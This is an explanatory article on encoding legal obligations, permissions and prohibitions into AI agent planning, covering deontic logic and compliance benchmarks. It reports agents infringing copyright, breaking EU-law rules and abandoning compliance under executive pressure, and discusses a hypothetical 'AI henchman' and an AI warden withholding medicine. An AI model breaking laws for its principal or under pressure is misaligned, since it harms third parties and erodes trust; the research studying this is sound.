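# Building legal and other norms into the planning of artificial agents

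## Norms, plans and practical reasoning

An artificial agent is a program or robot that acts on its surroundings to reach goals. Many such agents plan a series of actions before taking the first one. Laws, contracts, company policies and customs apply to much of what they might do, and a plan can reach its goal but break one of these rules on the way. Researchers have therefore tried to build the rules into the planning itself. They take methods for finding a course of action from AI planning, and ways of reasoning about rules from deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with obligation, permission and prohibition. The concept of intention, which comes from the philosophy of action, connects the two.

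### What a planner does

A planner is an algorithm that searches for a course of action. It needs a description of the initial state of the world, a goal and a list of available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards.

In *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a planning domain has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from doing action a in state s. If s does not meet the preconditions of a, γ(s, a) is undefined. A sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is a solution if the agent can perform the actions in order from the initial state and the final state satisfies the goal.

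Nau's example is a robot that carries containers between loading docks. The robot is empty at dock 3, and a container is at dock 1, which is adjacent. Suppose the goal is for the robot to be back at dock 3 with the container on it. The robot first moves to dock 1, which changes only its location. It then takes the container, which it can do because it is carrying nothing and is now at the same dock. Finally, it moves back to dock 3 with the container. The robot can't take the container first because they start at different docks, so the precondition for taking fails and γ gives no next state.

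This is classical planning, which simplifies greatly by assuming that there is one actor, that nothing changes unless the actor changes it, that each action has a single predictable outcome, and that the actor can observe everything. Nau acknowledges that most real settings break these assumptions, but considers the resulting errors tolerable if they are rare and do little harm. When norms are involved, the single-actor assumption is usually the first to fail, since a duty tends to be owed to someone else.

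A planner no longer has to be a purpose-built search program. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models and classical planners 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them and the best classical planner solved 234, while GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, solved none. A language model's plan may not be valid, so the team checked every answer with a validation program. Validity here covers only preconditions, effects and the goal, so a plan that breaks the law can pass.

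### Practical reasoning and intention

A planner returns a recipe for reaching a goal, and an agent may know many recipes for moving a container without intending to use any of them. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) reserves the word "plan" for what the agent has adopted. In that sense, a plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, that an agent intends to carry out to reach a goal.

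Adopting one takes practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* contrasts it with theoretical reasoning, which changes a person's beliefs rather than her intentions. Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. Some hold that it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, and that forming the intention is a further step outside reasoning. Others hold that it ends in the intention, or in the action itself.

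Whoever is right, a person can believe they ought to do something without intending to do it. The encyclopedia's example is someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to a conference paper. Similarly, a program might correctly derive that it ought to do something but have no mechanism for turning that conclusion into action. For anyone building an agent, then, the useful definition of practical reasoning is one on which it ends in an intention or an action, not only in a belief.

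The usual model gives such an agent beliefs about how things are, desires for how it would like them to be, and intentions, which are what it has settled on doing. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the underlying theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and the 1988 paper turned it into a design for a machine. Its central claim is that an intention is a commitment. An agent who plans to attend a meeting stops weighing other uses of the hour and works out how to get there. She ignores options that would keep her away, and she thinks about the rest of her day on the assumption that she will have attended. Reasoning from that kind of assumption matters especially for norms, because someone who intends to make a request can already take into account the duty that the request will create.

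Bratman and colleagues require an agent's plans to be consistent, which means, roughly, that she could carry them all out in a world where her beliefs are true. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch clashes with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not necessarily with a plan merely to buy the book, which leaves the means of payment open. Most plans are partial in this way, and the agent fills in the details as the time to act approaches.

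Bratman and colleagues argue that an agent should commit to plans, rather than choose the best action afresh at every moment, because deliberation takes time and the world changes meanwhile. In their design, a filter that needs little computation discards options incompatible with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. A second mechanism can override the filter when something important comes up. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes someone who has booked trains and a hotel for a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. Deciding whether to reconsider the plans is separate from deciding how to repair them after a change of mind, and a duty that arises halfway through a plan requires both decisions.

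One objection is that an agent with ample computing power for the task can deliberate from scratch, which makes the filter redundant. Cariani accepts this for tightly constrained environments but not for open-ended planning, such as steering a conversation or finishing a half-written script. Some philosophers also argue that an intention is just a complex of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies that this hardly matters for a machine, because intentions do a different job from mere desires, and that is reason enough to represent them separately. The reply seems right for the present purpose, since a builder who wants to keep an agent from settling on an unlawful act needs some place in the design where the agent settles on what to do.

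### Rules an agent can break

A norm is a rule of law, policy or custom about what someone must, may or must not do, and they can break it. An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one.

Logicians usually take one of these concepts as basic and define the others from it. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), you have borrowed a friend's car and must return it by noon. A thing is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory, so failing to return the car on time is forbidden. A thing is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory, so returning the car is permitted as well as obligatory. This sounds a little odd because people who say "you may" often mean that you are free either way. Logicians call an act of that kind optional, such as bringing the car back with a full charge.

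The analogy between obligation and permission and necessity and possibility is old and close, but it fails at one point. Whatever is necessary is true, but what is obligatory may not happen. As the encyclopedia entry puts it, "Obligations can be violated, and impermissible things do happen".

Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, make a corresponding distinction for databases between hard and soft constraints. It is a hard constraint that a person's age cannot go down, so a database that records a decrease contains an error. Soft constraints are rules that can be broken. For example, a salary ought not to go down and a borrower ought to return a library book within three weeks, but some salaries fall and some books come back late. A library whose database could not record an overdue book could not tell who owed a fine.

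A planner cannot choose an action unless its preconditions are met, so the loaded robot cannot take a second container. Suppose the warehouse also has a rule that robots must stay out of dock 1 while people are working there. A builder could add this rule to the preconditions for moving, and the planner would then never route the robot through dock 1 at those times. But the model would represent a forbidden move in the same way as an impossible one. If someone walked into the dock after the robot had entered, the model would not mark this as a breach, so the planner could not take the breach into account when deciding what the robot should do next.

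Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, also discuss agents that can decide whether to follow a norm. They argue that the model should explicitly represent norms alongside the particular obligations that follow from them in a given situation. Traditional deontic logic represents only the obligations. It also has an axiom that rules out conflicts between obligations, though Meyer and colleagues observe that such conflicts sometimes occur in real life.

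### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

Some norms concern states of affairs (a bank account ought not to be overdrawn), and others concern actions (the account holder ought to pay money in). Meyer and colleagues call these ought-to-be and ought-to-do, and argue that the two need different logics. An ought-to-be describes an ideal state and need not name anyone who has to bring it about, whereas an ought-to-do describes ideal behaviour and so needs an agent and an action.

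Knowledge of what actions do can take one from a rule about states to a rule about conduct. Meyer and colleagues show this with overseas trade, where a document called a bill of lading proves who owns the goods on a ship. They start with a rule about states: it ought to be that if the carrier has the goods, the seller has the bill. They then add two facts about actions. Once the seller hands over the goods, the carrier has them, and if the carrier does not hand over the bill, a seller who lacked it before still lacks it. They derive the rule that a seller without the bill must not hand over the goods unless the carrier hands over the bill at the same time. A planner's domain already contains the effects of actions, which are the facts this derivation adds.

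The philosopher John Horty has a counterexample to the view that an agent ought to do something just when it ought to be the case that she does it, a view that would make a separate notion of ought-to-do unnecessary. Pigozzi and van der Torre retell it. An agent with five dollars can gamble and end up with ten dollars or nothing, or she can refrain and keep the five. She gambles in the best outcome, the one with ten dollars. If what ought to be is whatever holds in the best outcome, then it ought to be that she gambles. But without knowing the odds, nobody would conclude that she ought to gamble.

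Horty's remedy is to rank actions instead of outcomes. One action ranks above another if every outcome it might have is at least as good as every outcome of the other, and the reverse does not hold. Gambling might bring ten dollars or nothing and refraining always brings five, so neither ranks above the other and the agent has no duty either way. The problem arises as soon as chance or other people can affect the result, but not in classical planning, where each action has only one outcome.

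### Avery and his doctor

In *Rights and Practical Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2023), Dong, Doder and colleagues combine the logic of rights with the logic of planning. They work with ought-to-do, attaching obligations to single actions. They leave ought-to-be for later, though they remark that it would suit the goals a planner receives. They develop their ideas through one story.

Avery suspects that he has an illness that would entitle him to early retirement. He wants to be sure before he applies, so he intends to have a medical test. He knows that patients have a legal right to know their results. Once the doctor has done the test and Avery has asked for the result, she has a duty to tell him. She may inform him, or she may break that duty by ignoring him. If she ignores him, he could give up on retiring early, or he could complain to the hospital director and expect to get his result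 that way.

| Action | Who acts | What it requires | What it brings about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Doctor | Nothing further | The doctor knows whether Avery is ill |
| Ask | Avery | Nothing further | The doctor can now inform or ignore him |
| Inform | Doctor | She knows the result and Avery has asked | Avery knows whether he is ill |
| Ignore | Doctor | Avery has asked | Avery can now complain |
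| Complain | Avery | The doctor has ignored him | The director has a duty to see that Avery learns the result |
| Apply for early retirement | Avery | Avery knows whether he is ill | The application is in |

Dong and colleagues mention the last action without formalising it, but it is Avery's goal. He can intend to take the test and to ask the doctor, but his success also depends on the doctor informing him, and for that he has to rely on the fact that she will be obliged to do so. A sensible plan for him therefore branches after he asks. He applies if the doctor's answer confirms the illness, and complains if she ignores the request.

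Anyone building an agent for a situation like this must determine which plans comply with the norms. The sequence test, ask and inform complies and enables Avery to apply. Testing without asking also complies, because the doctor has no duty to inform Avery without a request, but it leaves Avery uninformed. The sequence test, ask and ignore does not comply, although every step is possible.

The builder also has to decide what the agent should do when no plan complies. Once the doctor has ignored the request, every course of events that is still possible includes that breach. A check that only sorts whole courses of events into compliant and non-compliant will reject both complaining and giving up, even though complaining may still get Avery his result.

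## Why compliance has to be part of planning

An agent should consider norms as well as its goal while it forms its plan. A builder could instead have the agent plan for its goal alone and leave violations to a filter that inspects each action just before the agent takes it, or to a court that makes someone pay afterwards. Both are useful, but each lets through violations that the agent could have avoided if it had considered the norms while planning.

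### When no single step is at fault

Suppose a program does the doctor's job in Avery's case. It runs the test and deletes the result to free up storage, and then Avery asks for the result. The program had no duty to inform him until he asked, and now it cannot fulfil that duty. A filter that checks one action at a time would have allowed the deletion, and it would have nothing to block later, because the breach is a failure to inform Avery. To avoid the breach, the program has to anticipate, before deleting the result, that Avery may ask for it.

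Many real rules concern the order of steps. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats compliance as a property of the whole process, which nobody can judge from the final output alone. It breaks laws and security standards into small checkable rules and records which ones apply in sequence. For example, an agent has to authenticate itself before reading a database, and skipping that step can make later violations possible. Omissions are even harder to see from the output, because a report looks the same whether or not the agent checked for consent to use the data in it.

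A filter that kept a record of past actions could catch the missing authentication. But it might refuse a step too late, when the agent has no lawful way left to reach its goal or, as with the deleted result, to continue at all. A separate program can avoid that problem by verifying the complete plan before the agent starts. If the program rejects the plan, though, the agent needs another, and a planner that ignores the norms may keep proposing unlawful ones.

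### Enforcement before and after the act

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Law deters an act with the threat of a later sanction, such as a speeding fine, while architecture, such as a speed bump, makes the act difficult or impossible. Software is entirely a human design, so its makers can do much more through architecture than a town can with its roads.

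In one example, a prisoner needs a dose of medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The warden wants to punish the prisoner for a disrespectful remark and forges a physician's order for the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer can't return their call until the next day, which is too late. The prisoner could sue a human warden for damages, and the state would probably pay on the warden's behalf. But if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would get nothing, because the agent is not a person who can be sued, the medical staff acted on a false instruction, and the example assumes that the state is immune.

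A legislature could close that gap by making the state liable, but compensation would not reverse the damage to the prisoner's eyesight, which is permanent in both versions.

Sanctions also deter, but they may deter an AI agent less than a person. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal, the person it acts for, and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal. Such an agent doesn't fear prison and obeys the law only to keep its principal out of trouble. They compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully observes the speed limit. It will therefore weigh a sanction against what its principal gains from breaking the law.

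They would keep liability alongside design requirements, as the law already does for companies. US states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, directors must watch for violations by others in the company, and courts can dissolve a corporation that repeatedly breaks the law. Sanctions would still be needed for agents, because designs fail and the prospect of liability gives developers a reason to design carefully.

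Compliance also matters to people making their own plans. If Avery's doctor informed patients only when it suited her, he might have no reason to take the test, and the prospect of compensation would not give him the answer he needs before applying for retirement. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that law lets people coordinate, and cooperate without fearing that the other side will let them down. For that, others must be able to predict an agent's compliance, which is easier if the agent has built its duties into its plans than if it decides each time whether to honour them.

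### How often agents break rules on ordinary tasks

The case for building norms into planning would be weaker if capable agents complied without it. Three recent benchmarks tested whether language-model agents do, using legitimate tasks that the agents could complete lawfully.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in simulated organisations in the European Union. Sixty harmless requests were expanded with variants to 600, spread evenly over data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. Agents responded by calling software tools, and a program checked the values they passed to those tools against a rubric based on EU law. Each model received each request ten times, and an attempt counted as illegal if it included any unlawful value.

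Of the seven models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acted legally most often, in 55.3% of the attempts that counted, and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B least often, in 38.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 49.5%. The confidence intervals of the best and worst models overlap slightly, so the ranking is uncertain, but even the upper end of the best model's interval is below 65%. Putting the relevant legal text into Gemini's standing instructions and telling it to comply made hardly any difference.

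One weakness is that the team discarded every attempt in which the agent did not call the necessary tool. In the worst category, that left only about 30% of attempts. If some agents avoided calling the tool for good reason, the published rates understate their compliance. The test also covers only an agent's first response, so it can't detect violations that take several steps.

In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) looked more closely at why agents go wrong. Agents had to choose a picture to use on a website, on merchandise or in a pitch to investors. The pool held 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 copyrighted ones from a commercial library, matched in pairs that looked alike. To tell them apart, an agent had to use a tool it was given to read the copyright notice in a file's metadata. A suitable lawful picture was always available.

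The study covered eleven models, the newest from December 2025, and four versions of each request. These are some of the results for the website task, as the percentage of runs in which the agent or person chose a copyrighted picture:

| | Neutral request | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3 | 10.8 | 40.0 | 19.6 |
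| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6 | 10.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4 | 12.9 | 42.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6 | 24.2 | 53.3 | 64.6 |
| People without legal training | 35.7 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |

Half the pictures were copyrighted, so an agent choosing blindly would infringe in half of its runs. With a neutral request, Llama 4 Scout did no better than that, and the best models did only somewhat better. People did about as badly as the best models until someone mentioned copyright, and then they almost stopped infringing. (The human figures are rough, since the study had only 176 participants for all three tasks and four versions.)

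The last column of the table shows that telling the proprietary models not to worry about licences made them infringe less than a neutral request did, while the four models with openly available weights infringed more. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may lead the proprietary models to consider it. This fits what they found in the records of 100 runs that ended in a violation. In about 45%, the agent never opened the metadata. In another 25%, it saw the notice but went ahead, for instance because it assumed that the user had already obtained the rights or lost track of which files it had checked. It recognised the legal risk and put the user's wishes first in only about 10%.

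The most common failure was leaving out a check. A lawful plan for this task needs an action whose only purpose is to find out whether a later action is allowed. Classical planning assumes that the agent can already observe everything relevant, so such an action would serve no purpose in a classical plan. A filter on the final choice could also have caught these violations, but only if it read the metadata.

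MAC-Bench, a benchmark built by Zhao and colleagues, covers longer tasks, such as preparing a report on a department's salaries. It has 4,128 scenarios and 847 rules, drawn from sources such as European and Chinese data-protection law and security standards. The agents work in simulated companies with their own databases and file systems, and an auditing system checks the full log of each agent's actions. The compliance rate is the share of applicable rules that an agent followed, weighted by severity and averaged over runs.

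Zhao and colleagues report compliance rates without pressure for six models, all between 94% and 99%. An appeal to authority alone lowered compliance in these six by an average of 49 percentage points. When requests appeared to come from a senior executive with an urgent deadline, twelve models still completed between 81.5% and 98.2% of their tasks, but their compliance rates ranged from 18.2% to 52.1%. Under this combined pressure, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 98.2% of its tasks with a compliance rate of 35.2%. Anthropic's older Claude 3 had the highest compliance rate and completed 91.4% of its tasks.

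The high baseline seems to conflict with the results on EU law. One difference is that every agent in MAC-Bench was given a charter of its general obligations in its instructions. A reminder also helped a great deal in the copyright study, yet the text of EU law hardly helped Gemini, possibly because a reminder about copyright points to one obvious check, whereas an agent that reads an article of EU law still has to work out what it implies for the action the agent is considering.

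Compliance also varied with how the work was divided. With the same model, GPT-4o, a single agent that alternated between reasoning and acting had a compliance rate of 72.1% under pressure, against 38.5% for a hierarchy of agents. The hierarchy completed more tasks, 96.8% against 88.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the compliance gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part, such as writing a database query, and none considers the whole security policy. Their experiment does not isolate this cause, because the frameworks it compares differ in several ways. But the result is what one would expect if an agent can detect some violations only by considering the whole plan.

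Since all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

### Law as a target for design

The norms built into a planner could come from the developer, the user, a moral theory or the law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue for the law, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to design agents that refuse to act illegally, even when their principal orders it. Similarly, a human employee's duty to obey an employer covers only lawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues would start with central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic law of civil wrongs, and are unsure how much further to go. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following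 AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without trying to state a consensus.

Kolt, O'Keefe and colleagues base their case mainly on legitimacy. In a democracy, the public can take part in making laws and challenge them in court, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. By contrast, AI companies mostly write the rules for their own models, with little public involvement. Law is also more detailed than company rules, and when a legislature amends it, the standard the agent is meant to follow changes too.

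One objection is that law is often vague. Kolt and colleagues reply that so is every set of rules in ordinary language, including a company principle such as "uphold fairness", and that law at least has precedents and established methods of interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues add that language models can now read statutes and cases directly, whereas earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate the law into code. This is a good answer to the claim that vagueness makes law unusable, but an agent still has to act before any court has decided the question, and someone still has to translate the law for a planner that works with logical formulas. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that agents consult human lawyers in some cases, and leave open how much legal risk an agent may take.

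Law is also incomplete. Much harmful behaviour is legal, and legislators wrote most laws with people in mind, without considering what billions of fast-acting agents might do together. An agent might also follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues accept these limits and describe legal compliance as a lower bound, necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI.

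Unjust laws are harder to deal with, because complying with them does harm. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. But if AI systems choose which laws to follow, the law no longer applies equally to everyone. As one possible response, they suggest using international human rights as a standard for refusing, but they do not claim that this settles the matter. Even a reasonable law can do harm if an agent follows it too strictly. Someone driving to hospital in an emergency may have good reason to break the speed limit, and legal systems often excuse such violations, so a planner that treats every law as absolute would be stricter than the legal system.

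Finally, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI system could have legal duties even though it is not a legal person. Young children have rights but few duties, and an AI agent could have duties without rights, which would make it what they call a legal actor. They acknowledge that the historical precedent for this is slavery, and reject it as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. In Kolt and colleagues' version, a developer designs the agent to act as if the rules for people applied to it, so the agent does not need to have legal duties of its own. This version is enough for planning, which only requires information about what a rule forbids.

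Many offences also require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false. O'Keefe and colleagues reply, citing Bratman, that an intention may largely consist in a plan to bring something about. On that view, the plan an agent has adopted is evidence of what it intends. They also suggest leaving the mental element out, since an agent that never makes false statements to obtain property cannot commit that kind of fraud, whatever its state of mind. Leaving it out makes the rule easier to check but also stricter, because an honest mistake would count as a violation.

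## Writing obligations, permissions and prohibitions for a planner

A planner that works with logical formulas needs its norms written as formulas too. It is easy to say in English that Avery's doctor must inform him if he asks, but logicians have several ways to write this duty as a formula. These formulas lead to different conclusions when the doctor ignores his request, when the law makes an exception to her duty, or when she has a second duty at the same time.

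### The violation constant

In the 1950s the logician Alan Ross Anderson defined obligation using only necessity, possibility and a special proposition meaning roughly that someone is liable to a sanction. On his definition, something is obligatory if leaving it undone necessarily makes that proposition true. The logician Stig Kanger independently used a proposition meaning that all normative demands are met, and defined something as obligatory if meeting those demands requires it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach yields every theorem of standard deontic logic, the best-known system, in which obligation works much like necessity.

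It is less clear whether the approach explains what an obligation is. If the special proposition means that someone has broken a norm, the definition looks circular, because we can't tell whether someone has broken a norm without knowing what the norms require. But a planner doesn't need an explanation of obligation, only a way to mark the states that follow a breach. The special proposition can serve as that mark, and is then called a violation constant, written v.

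Dong and colleagues apply the idea to single actions at particular moments. Time branches in their model, with different actions at a moment t leading to different states at t + 1. The symbol □ₜ means "on every course of events still possible at t", and ◇ₜ means "on at least one of them".

| Norm | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation, O(a)ₜ | □ₜ(¬do(a)ₜ → vₜ₊₁) | Not doing a at t always brings a violation at t + 1 |
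| Prohibition, F(a)ₜ | □ₜ(do(a)ₜ → vₜ₊₁) | Doing a at t always brings a violation at t + 1 |
| Permission, P(a)ₜ | ◇ₜ(do(a)ₜ ∧ ¬vₜ₊₁) | It is possible to do a at t with no violation at t + 1 |

They write the doctor's duty as

□₀[do(test)₀ ∧ do(ask)₁ → □₂(¬do(inform)₂ → v₃)].

In every course of events, if the doctor does the test at time 0 and Avery asks at time 1, then a violation occurs at time 3 if the doctor fails to inform him at time 2. The part from □₂ onwards is the definition of O(inform)₂. A planner can therefore derive that the doctor must inform Avery once the test and the request have happened, but it cannot derive this if Avery never asks.

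Dong and colleagues add an axiom that a violation is always avoidable: ◇ₜ¬vₜ₊₁. It follows that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Suppose a is obligatory at t. By the axiom, some course of events open at t has no violation at t + 1. The agent does a on that course, since omitting an obligatory action would bring a violation. So the agent can do a without a violation, which is what it means for a to be permitted. Without the axiom, every course of events open at some moment could bring a violation, and by the definitions every action would then be both obligatory and forbidden.

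The logic also assumes that exactly one action happens at each moment. If the doctor must inform Avery at time 2 and some other action happens then, she has not informed him, which is a violation. So when one action is obligatory, every other action is forbidden at that moment. If every action but one is forbidden, the remaining one is obligatory, because some action has to happen.

Legal duties rarely work like this. A doctor who has to inform a patient may usually answer the phone first, and she may owe a second patient a result at the same time. In this logic, two duties to do different things at one moment contradict the axiom that a violation is avoidable. Avery and the doctor also share the single action allowed at each moment, so her duty at time 2 forbids him from doing anything then. Dong and colleagues concede that the result does not necessarily fit norms or the law, but defend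 it as suitable for a database of intended actions, which can hold only one action for each moment.

Part of the trouble is that O(a)ₜ allows only one moment to comply. The same language can express a deadline. The formula □₂(¬do(inform)₂ ∧ ¬do(inform)₃ → v₄) gives the doctor until time 3 to inform Avery, so she could answer the phone or inform the other patient at time 2. But if she did not inform Avery at time 2, every other action would be forbidden at time 3, including informing the other patient.

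A single violation constant v also does not record which norm someone has broken, so Meyer and colleagues use a separate constant for each norm. In their library example, the constant for a loan becomes true when the borrower keeps the book too long, and another rule then obliges the borrower to pay a two-dollar fine.

### Obligations with conditions

The doctor must inform Avery if he asks. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) reject writing conditional norms like this one as ask → O(inform), with the "if … then" of classical logic, because that connective makes a sentence true whenever its first part is false. If Avery never asks, then "if he asks, the doctor must inform him" and "if he asks, the doctor must ignore him" are both true.

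The □₀ at the front of Dong and colleagues' formula avoids the problem by extending the condition to courses of events in which Avery does ask. But the formula is rigid. If a court has sealed the medical record, the doctor's silence still counts as a violation. To allow for the court order, the builder has to rewrite the condition as "if he asks and no court has sealed the record", and then rewrite it again for each further exception.

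Many logicians instead use a separate notation, O(g|d), for "given d, g is obligatory". On one common reading, it is true if g holds in all the best situations where d holds, which requires ranking situations from better to worse. This allows exceptions. For example, the doctor ought to inform Avery given that he asks, but ought not to inform him given that he asks and a court has sealed the record. These obligations are consistent as long as no court has sealed the record in the best situations where he asks.

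A planner also has to derive an actual duty from the conditional norm, which it can do in two ways. Under factual detachment, the duty to do g follows once d is true. Under deontic detachment, it follows once d is obligatory, even if d never happens. Deontic detachment would be wrong for Avery's doctor. If Avery's employer obliges him to ask for his result and he doesn't, the doctor has still done nothing wrong by not informing him.

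However, factual detachment can produce a duty too late. In the encyclopedia entry's example, someone must visit Tom and, if she visits him, must hand him a letter from Jane. If the duty to hand over the letter arises only when she arrives, the letter may still be at home. A planner can avoid this by checking the norm's condition at every future step of a candidate plan. It would then find that a visit without the letter ends in a breach.

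Accepting both kinds of detachment without restriction leads to contradictions. One compromise is to allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This suits the doctor's duty well, since once Avery has asked, nobody can change the fact that he did.

### Rules with exceptions and fallbacks

In defeasible deontic logic, the builder can add an exception without rewriting the original rule. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, set out a version with three parts: a list of facts, a list of rules, and a relation > that records which rule is stronger when two conflict. The doctor's duty with its exception might look like this:

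- r₁: Tested, Asked ⇒O Inform
- r₂: Sealed ⇒P ¬Inform
- r₂ > r₁

The arrow ⇒ marks a defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless a stronger applicable rule defeats it. The letter after the arrow shows whether the conclusion is an obligation or a permission. When Avery has had the test and asked, r₁ obliges the doctor to inform him. If the record is sealed, r₂ defeats r₁ and the doctor may keep silent. Other rules, called defeaters, can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

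If two rules conflict and neither is stronger, neither obligation follows. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires entry in an emergency. Both rules apply to an ambulance responding to an emergency, and unless someone has ranked them, the driver has no duty to enter or to stay out. Both actions are then weakly permitted, which means only that no prohibition follows. A strong permission, such as r₂, is one that the rules state explicitly. Strong permissions matter mainly as exceptions to prohibitions or obligations. Writing such an exception as an obligation gives the wrong result. If a sign allows U-turns at a traffic light, a stronger rule with ⇒O would oblige every driver there to turn round.

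The same logic has a notation for fallbacks. The chain b₁ ⊗ b₂ means that b₁ is obligatory and that b₂ becomes obligatory if someone fails to do b₁. Governatori and colleagues apply it to a contract that requires a customer to pay within seven days of an invoice, or failing that to pay with 5% interest, or failing that with 10%. If the builder writes three separate rules, a customer who pays with 10% interest has broken two of them. With a single chain, the same customer has complied with the contract, though to a lower degree than by paying on time.

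That seems right for late payment, where the interest is something like a price. It is less convincing for their other example, an Australian law that forbids lending without a licence. They write the prohibition with a civil penalty of 2,000 units as its second link, so a company that lends illegally and pays the penalty counts as having complied. But the same section of the law provides for up to two years in prison, which suggests that the legislature did not mean to allow illegal lending for a fee. Likewise, under the chain "inform the patient, or failing that compensate him", a doctor who ignores Avery and pays him would count as compliant. To keep the breach on record, the builder should write the compensation as a separate rule.

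*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to constrain the planner of a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. One rule forbids the centre cell, and a stronger rule permits it while a sign is green. A chain obliges the robot to keep the cube out of the centre or, failing that, to move it out. When the sign is red, another rule requires the cube to be in the centre, which conflicts with the general prohibition. Neither rule is stronger, so it is weakly permitted for the cube to be in the centre and also to be outside it. Waldner and colleagues added a rule that obliges the robot to stop moving in this situation.

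### Norms about single facts

Engesser and Ciabattoni designed their Lightweight Deontic Logic for automated decisions, and wanted it to tolerate conflicting norms and remain easy to compute with. The designer lists explicit norms of the form **O**(x|c), "x is obligatory given c", and **F**(x|c), "x is forbidden given c". The condition c can combine facts with "and", "or" and "not", but x must be a single fact or another norm. This restriction on x is partly inspired by Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit philosophical school that understood each command as having a single goal.

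The doctor's duty becomes **O**(informed | tested ∧ asked). Together with the facts that Avery has had the test and asked, this norm implies O informed, an obligation in the actual situation. The logic adds only this inference and its counterpart for prohibitions to classical logic.

The reduction to classical logic is therefore short. A program can treat both **O**(informed | tested ∧ asked) and **O** informed as unanalysed propositions, like "it is raining". For each explicit norm, it adds one ordinary implication: if the norm exists and its condition is true, then the corresponding obligation or prohibition is true. It can then pass the resulting formulas to a standard solver for propositional logic. The earlier problem with "if … then" does not return, because the norm is a separate proposition and a false condition does not make it true.

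Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that deciding whether a formula can be true at all, known as satisfiability, is NP-complete in their lightweight logic, as it is in propositional logic. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Governatori and colleagues report linear complexity for defeasible deontic logic, but for the different task of working out what follows from given facts and rules. In the lightweight logic, working out the current duties is also easy when all the facts are known and no condition mentions another norm, because the program only has to check each condition once.

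The logic has no built-in exceptions. If Avery has had the test and asked, the obligation O informed follows even when a court has sealed the record. The builder can write the exception into the condition, or add a contrary norm with a greater weight, which the agent uses when deciding which norm to break.

An extended version allows conditions about what an agent believes. For example, a self-driving car may need to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass when there might be a cyclist on that side. One norm could forbid moving right if the car believes a cyclist is there, and another could forbid it if the car cannot rule a cyclist out. If the car has no belief either way, only the second applies. Someone writing a duty for a medical program would likewise have to decide whether the duty applies when the program is unsure that a patient's message was a request.

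### Four test cases

Deontic logicians test their systems on a set of short puzzles, usually called paradoxes. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) describe them as sanity checks and sort them by the principle of standard deontic logic that causes the problem. Four of the puzzles cover most of the problems that can arise.

In Ross's example, someone ought to mail a letter. In standard deontic logic, anything that follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory, so she also ought to mail the letter or burn it. She could then fulfil this second obligation by burning the letter.

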